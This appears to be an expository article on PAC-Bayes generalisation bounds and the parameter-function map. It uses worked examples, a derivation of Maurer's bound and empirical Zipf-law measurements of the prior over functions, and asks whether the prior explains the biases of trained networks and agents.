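# PAC-Bayes and the posterior over functions: what training selects, and whether this explains learned biases

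## Background: many functions fit the same data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. The examples don't determine the network's answers on other inputs, so a network that gets every example right could in principle get everything else wrong. In practice, trained networks do well on new inputs, and researchers have argued for decades about why.

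One proposed answer starts from the untrained network. A network with random weights already computes some function, and some functions come up far more often than others. In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued that, among the functions that fit the training examples, training mostly returns the ones that random weights often produce. In Bayesian terms, the probability of each function before any data are seen is the *prior*, and its probability given the data is the *posterior*. PAC-Bayes theory, which the paper also used, is a family of theorems that use a prior and a posterior to give a guarantee about error on new inputs (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct").

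If training does work this way, the idea applies to more than accuracy. A network might learn a behavior that nobody intended because the prior made that behavior likely.

### Training a network

Suppose we want to train a network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The *training set* S = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ)} is a list of m examples, each pairing an input x (a photograph) with its correct label y. A *loss* measures how badly the network does on an example. The simplest, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Engineers usually train on a smoother loss, because a tiny change in the weights rarely flips an answer, so counting mistakes rarely shows which way to adjust the weights.

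Training starts with *random initialisation*, which draws each weight from a simple distribution such as a bell curve. *Gradient descent* then repeatedly works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step, so chance affects both the starting weights and the batches.

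Chan (2020), in *Is Learning Feasible?*, a lecture at Purdue University, defines two error rates. The *training error* is the fraction of training examples that the function gets wrong. The *generalisation error* is the probability of a wrong answer on a new input from the same distribution as the training examples. Alquier (2021) points out in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* that nobody can compute the generalisation error exactly, because it depends on an unknown distribution. Researchers estimate it on a *test set* of examples kept out of training. The generalisation error covers only inputs from the same distribution, so a function with a low error on daylight photographs may still have a high error on photographs taken at night.

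Two weights and one example are enough to show why spare weights leave answers open. Let a model output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the single training example have input (1, 1) and label 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit it exactly: (1, 0) does, so does (0, 1), and so does (½, ½). On the new input (1, 0) these settings give 1, 0 and ½. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, states the general case: a linear model with more weights than data points can fit the data perfectly with infinitely many settings of the weights. (Many large language models do not have more weights than data points, as Wilson also notes, so the argument from exact fit applies to them less directly.)

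Neural networks have this freedom on a much larger scale. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues put random labels on the images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and SGD still brought the networks to zero training error. A network that can fit random labels could also fit the correct labels on its training set and give arbitrary labels everywhere else. With C classes and |T| test inputs, there are C^|T| ways to label the test set while getting every training example right (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*). For two classes, such as cats and dogs, and 100 test photographs, that comes to about 10³⁰ functions, almost all of which generalise badly.

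### Eight functions out of 256

Lin's lecture notes *Feasibility of Learning* include an example small enough to write out in full. The inputs are the 2³ = 8 strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111. Each function assigns yes or no to every input, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions.

Suppose a teacher labels five of the eight inputs: 000 is no, 001 is yes, 010 is yes, 011 is no and 100 is yes. A function that fits these labels can give either output on each of the other three inputs, so 2³ = 8 functions fit.

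| Function | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | no | no | no |
| f₂ | no | no | yes |
| f₃ | no | yes | no |
| f₄ | no | yes | yes |
| f₅ | yes | no | no |
| f₆ | yes | no | yes |
| f₇ | yes | yes | no |
| f₈ | yes | yes | yes |

All eight functions have zero training error. Two of them follow rules a person might well guess: f₁ is "yes if there is exactly one 1", and f₂ is "yes if the number of 1s is odd". Chan uses these same two rules and adds a sixth label, "no" for 101. Both rules fit this label too, because they differ only on 111.

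In every column of the table, four functions output yes and four output no. Someone who regards all eight as equally likely has therefore learned nothing from the five labels about the three remaining inputs. Lin concludes that learning is doomed if any function could be the true one. The solution is to weight the functions unequally. Machine-learning researchers call such a weighting an *inductive bias*, and it can help or hurt, depending on whether the true function is among those with high weight.

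Mingard and colleagues ran the same exercise with seven binary digits instead of three. That gives 128 inputs and 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs, which leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit, about 2 × 10¹⁹. A learner that picks among these at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. With an ordinary initialisation, the networks did much better than chance when the true function was simple, and poorly when it was very complex. So networks have an inductive bias that suits some tasks and not others.

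### Weights are one thing, functions another

Training can find different weights that compute the same function. Suppose a single artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is zero or more. Doubling all its weights doubles every total but changes no total's sign, so every answer stays the same. In a larger network, swapping two neurons in the same layer along with all their connections also leaves the function unchanged.

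The *parameter-function map* takes each weight setting θ to the function f_θ it computes. Many settings compute the same function, and the number (strictly, the volume) of settings differs from function to function. If function A comes from one setting with probability 0.10, and function B comes from thirty settings with probability 0.01 each, then the most probable setting computes A, but the most probable function is B, with probability 0.30. Wolpert made this point in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over 1-0 Functions Rather Than Weights* against the standard Bayesian reading of network training, which looks for the most probable weights. He showed that finding the most probable function requires adding a correction, which tilts the result towards functions with short descriptions.

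The idea that much is settled before training is about as old. In *Exhaustive Learning*, Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990) treated a network as one member of a large ensemble. They showed that, in their setting, the improvement with more examples depends only on how the ability to generalise is distributed across the ensemble before any learning.

Experiments need a workable definition of "the same function" because nobody can compare two networks on every possible input. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) identifies a function by its answers on the training set and one fixed test set. For yes/no tasks with zero training error, a function is then a string of 0s and 1s, one digit for each test input. Two networks that agree on the whole test set count as the same function, even if they would disagree on some other input.

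### Prior, likelihood, posterior

The *prior over functions*, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn initial weights computes f. In symbols,

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] P_par(θ) dθ,

where P_par is the distribution of the initial weights and the bracket is 1 when the weights θ compute f and 0 when they do not. The integral adds up the share of random weight settings that land on f. How unequal these shares are is a matter for measurement.

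The *likelihood*, P(S|f), is the probability of the training labels if f is the true function. When the labels contain no noise it is 1 if f gets every training example right, and 0 if it gets even one wrong. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *Bayesian posterior*:

P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S).

The denominator P(S), the *marginal likelihood*, is the total prior probability of the functions that fit the training set. It is also the chance that a network with random weights would fit the whole training set without any training. Functions that don't fit the training set have zero posterior probability, and the rest keep their prior proportions.

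In the three-input case, if all 256 functions have the same prior probability, then P(S) = 8/256 = 1/32 and each of the eight functions that fit the data has posterior probability 1/8, so the posterior favors none of them. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that the prior gives 1/16 to f₁, 1/32 to f₂ and 1/192 to each of the other six. Then P(S) = 1/8, and dividing by it gives posterior probabilities of 1/2 for f₁, 1/4 for f₂ and 1/24 for each of the others. A function drawn from this posterior answers no on 110 with probability 5/6, although the five labels are unchanged and none of them is for 110.

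One more quantity measures how far a distribution Q has moved from a distribution P. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(f) log [Q(f) / P(f)],

with the sum running over all functions. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it becomes infinite if Q gives weight to a function that P rules out. The order matters, since KL(P‖Q) is in general a different number. For a Bayesian posterior with exact fitting, every surviving function has Q(f)/P(f) = 1/P(S), so the whole sum collapses to log [1/P(S)]. With logarithms to base 2 the equal prior gives log₂ 32 = 5 bits, one for each label. The lopsided prior gives only log₂ 8 = 3 bits. It had put more of its weight on functions that turned out to fit, so it had less far to move. PAC-Bayes bounds charge for this distance.

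### Policies, rewards and regret

In *reinforcement learning*, the network controls an agent, such as a simulated mouse in a maze, and is trained to raise a score rather than to match labels. A *policy* is a function from the agent's observations to its actions, or to probabilities of actions. The *reward* is a number that the environment returns for an action, such as 1 for reaching the cheese. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less.

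Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, write R(w) for the expected return of the policy with weights w, and define its *regret* as

G(w) = R_max − R(w),

the gap between the best expected return that any setting of the weights achieves and the return of this one. Regret does here what loss does for labelled examples. It also leaves ties. If the cheese lies diagonally across an empty room, going up first and going left first take equally many steps, and a policy that always starts with up has the same zero regret as one that tosses a coin. Because regret comes in degrees, a policy cannot simply pass or fail as a function does under the 0–1 likelihood. Elliott and colleagues use a *Gibbs posterior* instead, which shrinks the prior weight of a policy exponentially as its estimated regret grows.

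### One run, one function

A single training run ends with one setting of the weights, and so with one function rather than a posterior. "Training selects a posterior" can only be a claim about how often each function occurs when the same network is trained many times on the same data, each time from fresh random weights. When Mingard and colleagues trained from 1,000 independent initialisations on their seven-digit task, the networks arrived at many different functions, all with zero training error.

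The frequencies of the functions that such runs produce form the *optimiser's distribution*. A function has a high probability in this distribution if training leads to it from a large share of the possible starting points. In their 2020 experiments, Mingard and colleagues estimated the distribution by training between 10,000 and a million networks for each set-up. They usually stopped training each network after the first pass through the data that left it with no training errors.

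In principle, one could estimate the *Bayesian posterior* without any training by drawing random weights many times, keeping only the networks that fit every training example, and counting how often each function appears among them. This would take far too long for any realistic training set, so researchers approximate the posterior mathematically. Its definition doesn't involve gradients, steps or batches, and there is no obvious reason why gradient descent should reproduce it.

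PAC-Bayes theory uses "posterior" in yet another sense. The *PAC-Bayes posterior*, Q, is any distribution over functions or weights chosen after seeing the data. Alquier defines it as a rule that assigns a probability distribution to each possible data set. It need not come from Bayes' rule or gradient descent. The only restriction is on the prior, which must not depend on the training set.

In the three-input example, all of these can differ while fitting the five labels perfectly. With the invented prior, the Bayesian posterior gives probability 1/2 to f₁, 1/4 to f₂ and 1/4 to the other six functions combined. If 1,000 training runs ended in f₁ 700 times, in f₂ 200 times and in each of the others about 17 times, the KL divergence of the optimiser's distribution from the Bayesian posterior would be about 0.14 bits, a small difference. A theorist might choose a Q that puts all its weight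 on f₁. This is a legitimate PAC-Bayes posterior, and its KL divergence from the prior is 4 bits, compared with 3 bits for the Bayesian posterior.

Valle Pérez and colleagues connected the three by assuming that SGD samples close to uniformly from the weight settings with zero training error, an assumption they themselves called informal. If it holds, the optimiser's distribution is roughly the Bayesian posterior, which can then be used as Q. The argument depends heavily on this assumption. Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, acknowledges that the resulting bound is rigorously proven only for networks trained by exact Bayesian sampling, which nobody uses in practice.

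The first question is whether the optimiser's distribution lies close to the Bayesian posterior. If it does, the second is whether the prior P(f), which the architecture and random initialisation fix before training, explains the particular biases of trained networks and agents. Answering yes to the first question does not settle the second. For example, an agent that always heads for the top-left corner of its maze may do so because such policies are common among random networks, or because the cheese was often in that corner during training. The posterior would favour the corner in both cases, but the prior would explain the bias only in the first.

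## The PAC-Bayes bound and what it claims

PAC-Bayes theorems connect a distribution over functions to the error on new inputs. Guedj (2019) credits the first to David McAllester, who built on remarks by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson. By Alquier's account, McAllester's first paper, *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998), focused on finite or countable sets of functions, and *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999) extended the result to sets of any size. Many variants followed. The one below comes from Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2013), which other authors date to 2004.

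Write ε(f) for the generalisation error of a function f and ε̂(f) for its training error on m examples. If Q is a distribution over functions, ε(Q) and ε̂(Q) are the averages of these errors when f is drawn from Q. Fix a prior P before seeing the data, and choose a small number δ, such as 0.05. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every distribution Q satisfies

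ε(Q) ≤ ε̂(Q) + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)] / 2m ).

The logarithms are natural, so the KL divergence is now in nats rather than bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The "probably" in "probably approximately correct" refers to δ, the chance of drawing a training set for which the inequality fails. The square-root term limits how far the generalisation error can exceed the training error. It shrinks as m increases and grows as Q moves away from P.

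### Why the bound needs a prior

Suppose first that we pick a single function f before drawing the training set. Its training error ε̂(f) is an average of m independent zeros and ones, with expected value ε(f). By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that ε(f) exceeds ε̂(f) by more than s is at most e^(−2ms²). Setting this bound equal to δ gives s = √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), which is about 0.039 for m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

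This reasoning fails for a trained network. A network that has memorised 1,000 random yes/no labels has zero training error, so the formula would put its error on new inputs below 4%, when the true figure is 50%. The formula holds only if the function was chosen without looking at the examples, but training selects a function that does well on those examples.

One repair is to make the inequality hold for all the candidate functions at once. If there are M functions, we can allow each one's inequality to fail with probability at most δ/M. The chance that any of them fails is then at most δ, and ln(1/δ) in the bound becomes ln(M/δ). Alquier attributes the extra ln M to having to learn which of the M functions is best.

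Nothing forces us to divide δ equally, though. Let function f have failure probability δP(f), where P is any distribution fixed in advance. The total is still δ, and every function now satisfies

ε(f) ≤ ε̂(f) + √( [ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2m ).

The higher a function's prior probability, the tighter its bound. The probabilities must add up to 1, so no prior can give every function a tight bound. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) derives almost the same formula from McAllester's theorem by putting all of Q's weight on f, which makes KL(Q‖P) equal to ln(1/P(f)).

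Extending the bound from single functions to distributions helps in two ways. First, if P is a distribution over continuous weights, any exact weight setting has probability zero and an infinite bound, while a distribution over a small region of settings has a finite one. Second, when many functions fit the data, spreading Q over them keeps it closer to the prior than picking one. In the three-input example above, the KL divergence from the prior was 4 bits with all the probability on f₁ and 3 bits for the Bayesian posterior.

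### Deriving the bound

The proof measures the gap between training and generalisation error in a slightly unusual way, with the KL divergence between two biased coins. If one coin lands heads with probability p and the other with probability q, this is

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

We want to show that kl(ε̂(f)‖ε(f)) is small on average when f comes from Q. This is difficult because Q may depend on the training set in any way.

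*Change of measure.* Let h(f) be any number attached to each function. Then for every Q,

E_Q[h] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^h],

where E_Q and E_P are averages over functions drawn from Q and from P. To see why, rewrite the average under P as an average under Q by multiplying each term by P(f)/Q(f). The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

ln E_P[e^h] ≥ E_Q[ h − ln(Q/P) ] = E_Q[h] − KL(Q‖P).

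Alquier traces this inequality to Kullback for finite sets and to Donsker and Varadhan in general. It bounds an expectation under Q using an expectation under P, and Q appears on the right-hand side only in the KL term. The proof applies it with h(f) = m · kl(ε̂(f)‖ε(f)).

*Concentration under the prior.* Now consider a single function whose generalisation error is ε. On m independent examples, the number k of its mistakes follows the binomial distribution, so k mistakes have probability C(m,k) ε^k (1 − ε)^(m−k), where C(m,k) counts the ways of choosing which k examples it gets wrong. When there are k mistakes,

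e^(m·kl(k/m‖ε)) = (k/m)^k (1 − k/m)^(m−k) / [ε^k (1 − ε)^(m−k)].

Multiplying the two and adding up over k makes the unknown ε cancel:

E_S[e^(m·kl(ε̂(f)‖ε(f)))] = Σₖ C(m,k) (k/m)^k (1 − k/m)^(m−k) ≤ 2√m.

Here E_S is the average over training sets. Maurer proved the last inequality for m ≥ 8 and showed that the sum is at least √m, so this step can't be improved much. An older version of the theorem had a larger term here. With 10,000 examples, the smaller term lowers the guaranteed failure probability of the same bound from 1 in 100 to below 1 in 10,000.

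The bound 2√m is the same for every function, so it also holds on average over functions drawn from P. Since P does not depend on the training set, we can swap the two averages and get E_S E_P[e^h] ≤ 2√m.

*Markov's inequality.* If a quantity is never negative and its average is A, it exceeds A/δ with probability at most δ. The quantity E_P[e^h] depends only on the training set, and its average is at most 2√m. So with probability at least 1 − δ it is no larger than 2√m/δ. Putting this into the change of measure and dividing by m gives

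E_Q[kl(ε̂(f)‖ε(f))] ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)] / m.

This is also why the theorem covers every Q at once. Whether a training set is lucky depends on P but not on Q, so if the set is lucky, the inequality holds for any Q, no matter how we choose it.

Because kl is convex, the divergence between the average errors, kl(ε̂(Q)‖ε(Q)), is no larger than the average divergence on the left. Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)², then gives the square-root form.

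### A fixed prior and independent examples

The proof uses the independence of the examples to give k a binomial distribution, and Laviolette's *La théorie PAC-Bayes en apprentissage supervisé* identifies this as the step that fails without independence. A thousand frames from ten videos, for instance, provide much less information about new videos than a thousand unrelated photographs would, and the theorem doesn't apply to the frames with m = 1,000. An agent's successive observations are also dependent, so *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) treats each whole environment as one example when applying the bounds to robots.

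Swapping the averages requires the prior to be independent of the training set. Suppose we instead choose P after training and put all its weight on the function that memorised 1,000 random labels. If Q equals P, the KL divergence and the training error are both zero. The formula then gives an error bound of 0.06, even though the function is wrong half the time on new data.

Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, note that the prior P may depend on the distribution the data come from, but not on the sample. It may also depend on other data, so one can build P on half of the examples and apply the bound to the other half.

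The prior of an untrained network meets the condition if the engineers chose the architecture and initialisation without looking at the training set, but not if they tried several architectures on that set and kept the best. Alquier corrects for this selection by listing the candidates in advance, giving candidate j a probability p(j), and adding ln(1/p(j)) to the KL term. For 1,000 equally likely candidates, this adds only 6.9 nats.

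### The bound in numbers

Let m = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and the training error be 0.02. Then ln(2√m/δ) is about 7.1, and the bound depends only on the KL divergence. The table compares the square-root form with the slightly stronger form we have before applying Pinsker's inequality.

| KL(Q‖P) in nats | Square-root form | kl form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
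| 5,000 | 1.60 | 0.99 |

With a KL divergence of 50, the square root is √(57.1/2,000) ≈ 0.17, and adding the training error gives a bound of 0.19. This bound is *non-vacuous* because it is well below 0.5, the error rate of guessing yes or no at random. With a KL divergence of 5,000, the bound is 1.60, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1.

A KL divergence of 50 nats between Q and the prior is enough for Q to put all its probability on a single function whose prior probability is only 2 × 10⁻²². Fifty nats is about 72 bits, while the 1,000 yes/no labels in the training set can hold up to 1,000 bits. The bound is good when the divergence is far smaller than the amount of information the labels can hold.

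More data tightens the bound if the KL divergence stays constant. At 5,000 nats, about 88,000 examples would bring the bound back down to 0.19. But the divergence usually grows, because fitting more examples moves Q further from the prior. Maurer calls growth faster than ln m the generic case in machine learning.

Alquier gives an example in which a careless prior makes the bound useless. A small network has 1,000,100 weights, each either +1 or −1, and the prior gives all 2^1,000,100 settings equal probability. Each setting then has a negative log prior probability of about 693,000 nats. With 10,000 training images and no training errors, the bound on the error is about 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58, which seems to be a slip, but both values are useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.) Even a million images would only reduce the bound to 0.59, which is worse than the 0.5 error rate of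 tossing a coin. The prior treats every weight setting as distinct, even though many of them compute the same function.

### Which Q gives the lowest bound

The theorem holds for every Q, so it is natural to ask which one makes the right-hand side smallest. The answer is simplest for a variant due to Olivier Catoni. Choose a number β > 0 in advance. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

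ε(Q) ≤ ε̂(Q) + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] / (βm) + β/8.

The proof follows the same steps as before but uses Hoeffding's inequality instead of the binomial sum. People call this bound the linear form because the KL divergence is no longer under a square root. In the worked example with a KL divergence of 50, β = 1 gives a bound of 0.198, and the best β, about 0.65, gives 0.183.

Picking the best β after seeing the data requires a correction to the bound. Banerjee and Montúfar point out that two published bounds are wrong because they omit it. Trying K values of β, listed beforehand, adds ln K to the KL term. Maurer's bound avoids the need to choose β. According to *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020), it behaves like the linear form for all β at once, with an extra (1/m) ln √m.

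Only two terms of the linear form depend on Q, namely ε̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/(βm). To minimise their sum, define a new distribution

G(f) = P(f) e^(−βm ε̂(f)) / Z, with Z = E_P[e^(−βm ε̂)].

This is the *Gibbs posterior*. Since m ε̂(f) is the number of training mistakes, each mistake multiplies a function's prior weight by e^(−β). The number Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now write out the KL divergence of Q from G:

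KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) + βm ε̂(Q) + ln Z.

Rearranging,

ε̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/(βm) = [KL(Q‖G) − ln Z] / (βm).

Only the KL(Q‖G) term on the right-hand side depends on Q, and it is zero when Q = G and positive otherwise. So the Gibbs posterior is the unique minimiser, and the minimum is −ln Z/(βm).

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and β = 1, then e^(−m × loss) is the likelihood of the whole training set, and the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. The simple bound above doesn't cover this loss, because it has no upper limit. Guedj calls the wider practice of using a loss in place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule "generalised Bayes".

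The minimum depends on the prior only through Z, and Z depends only on how much prior probability lies at each level of training error. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that the same is true of most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature. The number of weights does not appear, nor does anything else about the set of functions.

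Their smallest example has two functions and 500 training examples. One function makes no training mistakes, the other is wrong half the time, and each has prior probability ½. With β = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the bound for the Gibbs posterior is 0.062. If the prior instead puts all its weight on one function with training error 0.1, the bound rises to 0.155, even though the average training error under the prior falls from 0.25 to 0.1. A prior can therefore include many bad functions and still give a low bound, if it also gives a fair amount of weight to very good ones.

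The weight that the prior must put on accurate functions can be tiny. Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate what Catoni's bound requires to guarantee 1.5% error with 60,000 examples, the size of the training set in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The prior must put a little over 5 × 10⁻¹² of its weight on functions with a training error below 1.65%. A labeller that guesses each digit at random has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of achieving such a low error.

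A good PAC-Bayes bound on real data requires a prior under which real labels are much easier to fit than random ones. Suppose instead that a prior had the same distribution of training errors on real and random labels. The best bound would then be the same for both. No function can predict random labels for new inputs better than chance, so a valid bound must be poor on random labels, and it would be equally poor on the real ones.

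### Exact fitting and the marginal likelihood

Large networks often fit their training set perfectly. As β grows, the Gibbs posterior penalizes each training error more heavily, and in the limit it assigns zero probability to every function that makes one. It then equals the Bayesian posterior P(f|S) for labels without noise, and Z decreases to the marginal likelihood P(S).

The linear bound itself is no help in this limit, because its last term, β/8, grows without end. But the same conclusion follows without β. If Q contains only functions that fit the training set, then

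KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(S)) + KL(Q‖P(·|S)).

This holds because P(f) = P(S) P(f|S) for every function that fits. The KL divergence of any such Q from the prior is at least ln(1/P(S)). The Bayesian posterior attains this minimum, and every other choice exceeds it by exactly its KL divergence from the Bayesian posterior. In the three-input example, the invented optimiser's distribution lay 0.14 bits from the Bayesian posterior, so its KL divergence from the prior is 3.14 bits.

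Now go back to the kl form of the theorem and set the training error to zero. Since kl(0‖q) = −ln(1 − q), the Bayesian posterior satisfies

−ln(1 − ε(Q)) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2√m/δ)] / m,

or, solved for the error,

ε(Q) ≤ 1 − exp( −[ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2√m/δ)] / m ).

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) named this the *marginal-likelihood bound* in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, where they developed it for neural networks from a result in McAllester's first paper. When the exponent is small, the bound is roughly ln(1/P(S))/m, so for fixed P(S) it falls as 1/m rather than 1/√m. With m = 1,000 and ln(1/P(S)) = 50, the bound is 0.056, compared with 0.17 for the square-root form.

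A prior with no useful preference among functions is a good check on the bound. If it treats each new yes/no label as a coin toss, then P(S) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and ln(1/P(S)) is 693. The bound is then 0.504, almost exactly the error rate of guessing.

The same idea connects the marginal likelihood P(S) to performance on new inputs. P(S) is the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on through the training set. Each factor is the chance that a function drawn from the posterior on the earlier examples gets the next label right, so ln(1/P(S))/m is the average negative log of these chances. If P(S) is large, the posterior must have predicted most of the later labels correctly when their inputs were still new.

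All of this concerns the average error of functions drawn from Q, while a training run delivers one function. For exact fitting, a short argument covers a single draw. A function with generalisation error ε(f) fits all m independent examples with probability (1 − ε(f))^m. Define a score that is (1 − ε(f))^(−m) if f fits the training set and 0 if it does not. Averaged over training sets, the score of every function is 1 (leaving aside functions that are always wrong, which can never fit), and so is its average over the prior. By Markov's inequality, the prior average is at most 1/δ for all but a fraction δ of training sets. Only the functions that fit contribute to it, and their total prior probability is P(S), so their average score under the Bayesian posterior is at most 1/(δP(S)). A second use of Markov's inequality, this time over the draw of f, shows that with probability at least 1 −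 γ

−ln(1 − ε(f)) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / m.

With the numbers above and γ = 0.05, at least 95% of draws from the posterior have an error below 5.5%. Some functions with far higher errors may also fit the training set, but together they make up at most 5% of the posterior.

### From a guarantee to an explanation

The theorem places few conditions on the prior. If the prior is badly wrong, the bound becomes loose but still holds. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, by contrast, the prior expresses beliefs about the true function, and the conclusions depend on how accurate those beliefs are. In the journal version of *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, McAllester (1999) set out to combine an informative prior with guarantees that hold for every source of independent examples, including those the prior's author did not expect.

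The theorem also places no conditions on Q, so it does not explain which Q training produces. The Gibbs posterior is the distribution that minimises the bound, but gradient descent minimises the training loss, and the theorem does not imply that it ends up at the same distribution. Valle-Pérez and Louis accept that their bound does not cover differences between optimisers. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a network with a loose bound may still generalise very well.

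To guarantee accuracy alone, training only has to match the posterior roughly. Suppose training always fits the data exactly but produces some functions up to 100 times as often as the Bayesian posterior would. By the identity above, the KL term rises by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. With 1,000 examples, this adds less than half a percentage point to the error bound.

The same factor of 100 could greatly change how often a particular learned behavior appears. Suppose the posterior gives probability 0.99 to policies that treat two corners of a maze alike and 0.01 to policies that prefer the left one. An optimiser that produced the left-preferring policies 90 times as often as the posterior does would show the preference in 90% of its runs, yet the bound would hardly change. So a good bound is weak evidence about which of the functions that fit the data training selects.

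To get from the guarantee to an explanation of what networks learn, one has to add several premises, none of which follows from the theorem:

1. The prior over functions is very uneven, and it gives a good deal of weight to functions that suit real tasks. In terms of the bound, P(S) on real labels must be far larger than it would be for random ones.
2. Reweighting by the likelihood, or by a Gibbs factor with some β, is a fair description of what the data do to the prior. The prior's preferences must survive among the functions that fit.
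3. Gradient descent reaches each function about as often as the posterior probability of that function implies. Explaining accuracy needs only rough agreement, but explaining a specific bias needs much closer agreement.
4. The bound lies near the measured error and moves with it when somebody changes the data or the architecture. Otherwise it could be true and still have little to do with the reason the network generalises.
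5. For agents, regret can take the place of training error, even though an agent's own actions partly determine which data it sees.
6. Among policies that earn the same reward, the prior favours the ones with the bias in question. If it doesn't, the bias must come from the training data or from the optimiser.
7. The prior's preferences also govern behavior in situations unlike those in training. The bound gives no support for this, since it covers only new examples from the same distribution.

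## The prior: which functions a network computes before training

For a very small network, we can work out P(f) by hand. Suppose a single neuron has two binary inputs and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. Both weights are drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero. The output for input 00 is always 0. The other three outputs depend only on the signs of w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂. These signs divide the plane of weight settings into six wedges, and each wedge computes a different function.

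| Inputs that get a yes | Share of weight settings, P(f) |
|---|---|
| none | 1/4 |
| 01, 10 and 11 | 1/4 |
| 10 and 11 | 1/8 |
| 01 and 11 | 1/8 |
| 10 only | 1/8 |
| 01 only | 1/8 |

A uniform prior would give each of the 16 possible functions a probability of 1/16. The neuron gives ten of them zero probability, and it computes the two with zero or three yes answers twice as often as each of the other four. Zero, one, two and three yes answers are therefore equally likely. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about such counts that holds for any symmetric distribution of the weights. But among functions with the same number of yes answers, normally distributed weights favoured simple functions more strongly than uniformly distributed weights did. The paper's intuitive explanation for the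 preference is that complex functions typically require the weights to satisfy more conditions, which leaves a smaller region of weight settings.

### Ten billion random networks

For larger networks, researchers estimate P(f) by drawing random weights and counting how often each function appears. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes/no output. Its neurons were *ReLUs*, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They drew ten billion weight settings from one distribution and ten million from each of several others. For each setting, they recorded the network's answers to all 128 possible inputs, then counted how often each string of answers came up.

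Under a uniform prior, each of the 2¹²⁸ functions would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would be about 10⁻¹⁹. The random networks repeated some functions a great many times. When the team ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the probability at rank r closely followed *Zipf's law*,

P(r) = 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1/(89r),

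with no adjustable parameters. This gives the most common function a probability of about 1% and the hundred-millionth about 10⁻¹⁰, which is as low as a sample of ten billion can reach. So the measured probabilities span roughly eight orders of magnitude. The paper's much larger figure, 39 orders of magnitude, assumes that the law continues all the way to the last of the 2¹²⁸ functions.

A smaller problem allows a check on that assumption. Mingard's (2025) Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, examined how random networks label 20 inputs. There are only about a million possible labellings, and 100 million samples cover nearly all of them. Zipf's law held over most of the range for several kinds of network, including transformers. The probabilities of the few most common functions were irregular, and those of the rarest fell faster than the law predicts.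 The extrapolation to 39 orders of magnitude is therefore reasonable as a rough figure, though its far end is uncertain.

Under Zipf's law, the hundred million most probable functions together have only about a fifth of the total probability, so roughly four random networks in five compute a function too rare for the experiment to measure. A typical random network does not compute a simple function, because although each simple function is far more probable than each complex one, there are far more complex ones. The number of functions with a shortest description of K bits grows as 2^K, so if each has a probability of about 2^(−K), all levels of complexity come up about equally often. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution of this kind in a ten-layer network with an ordinary initialisation (*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, 2023, the preprint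 of the 2025 paper described above). Under a uniform prior, by contrast, the probability of a complexity level doubles with each extra bit, so nearly all draws are close to maximally complex.

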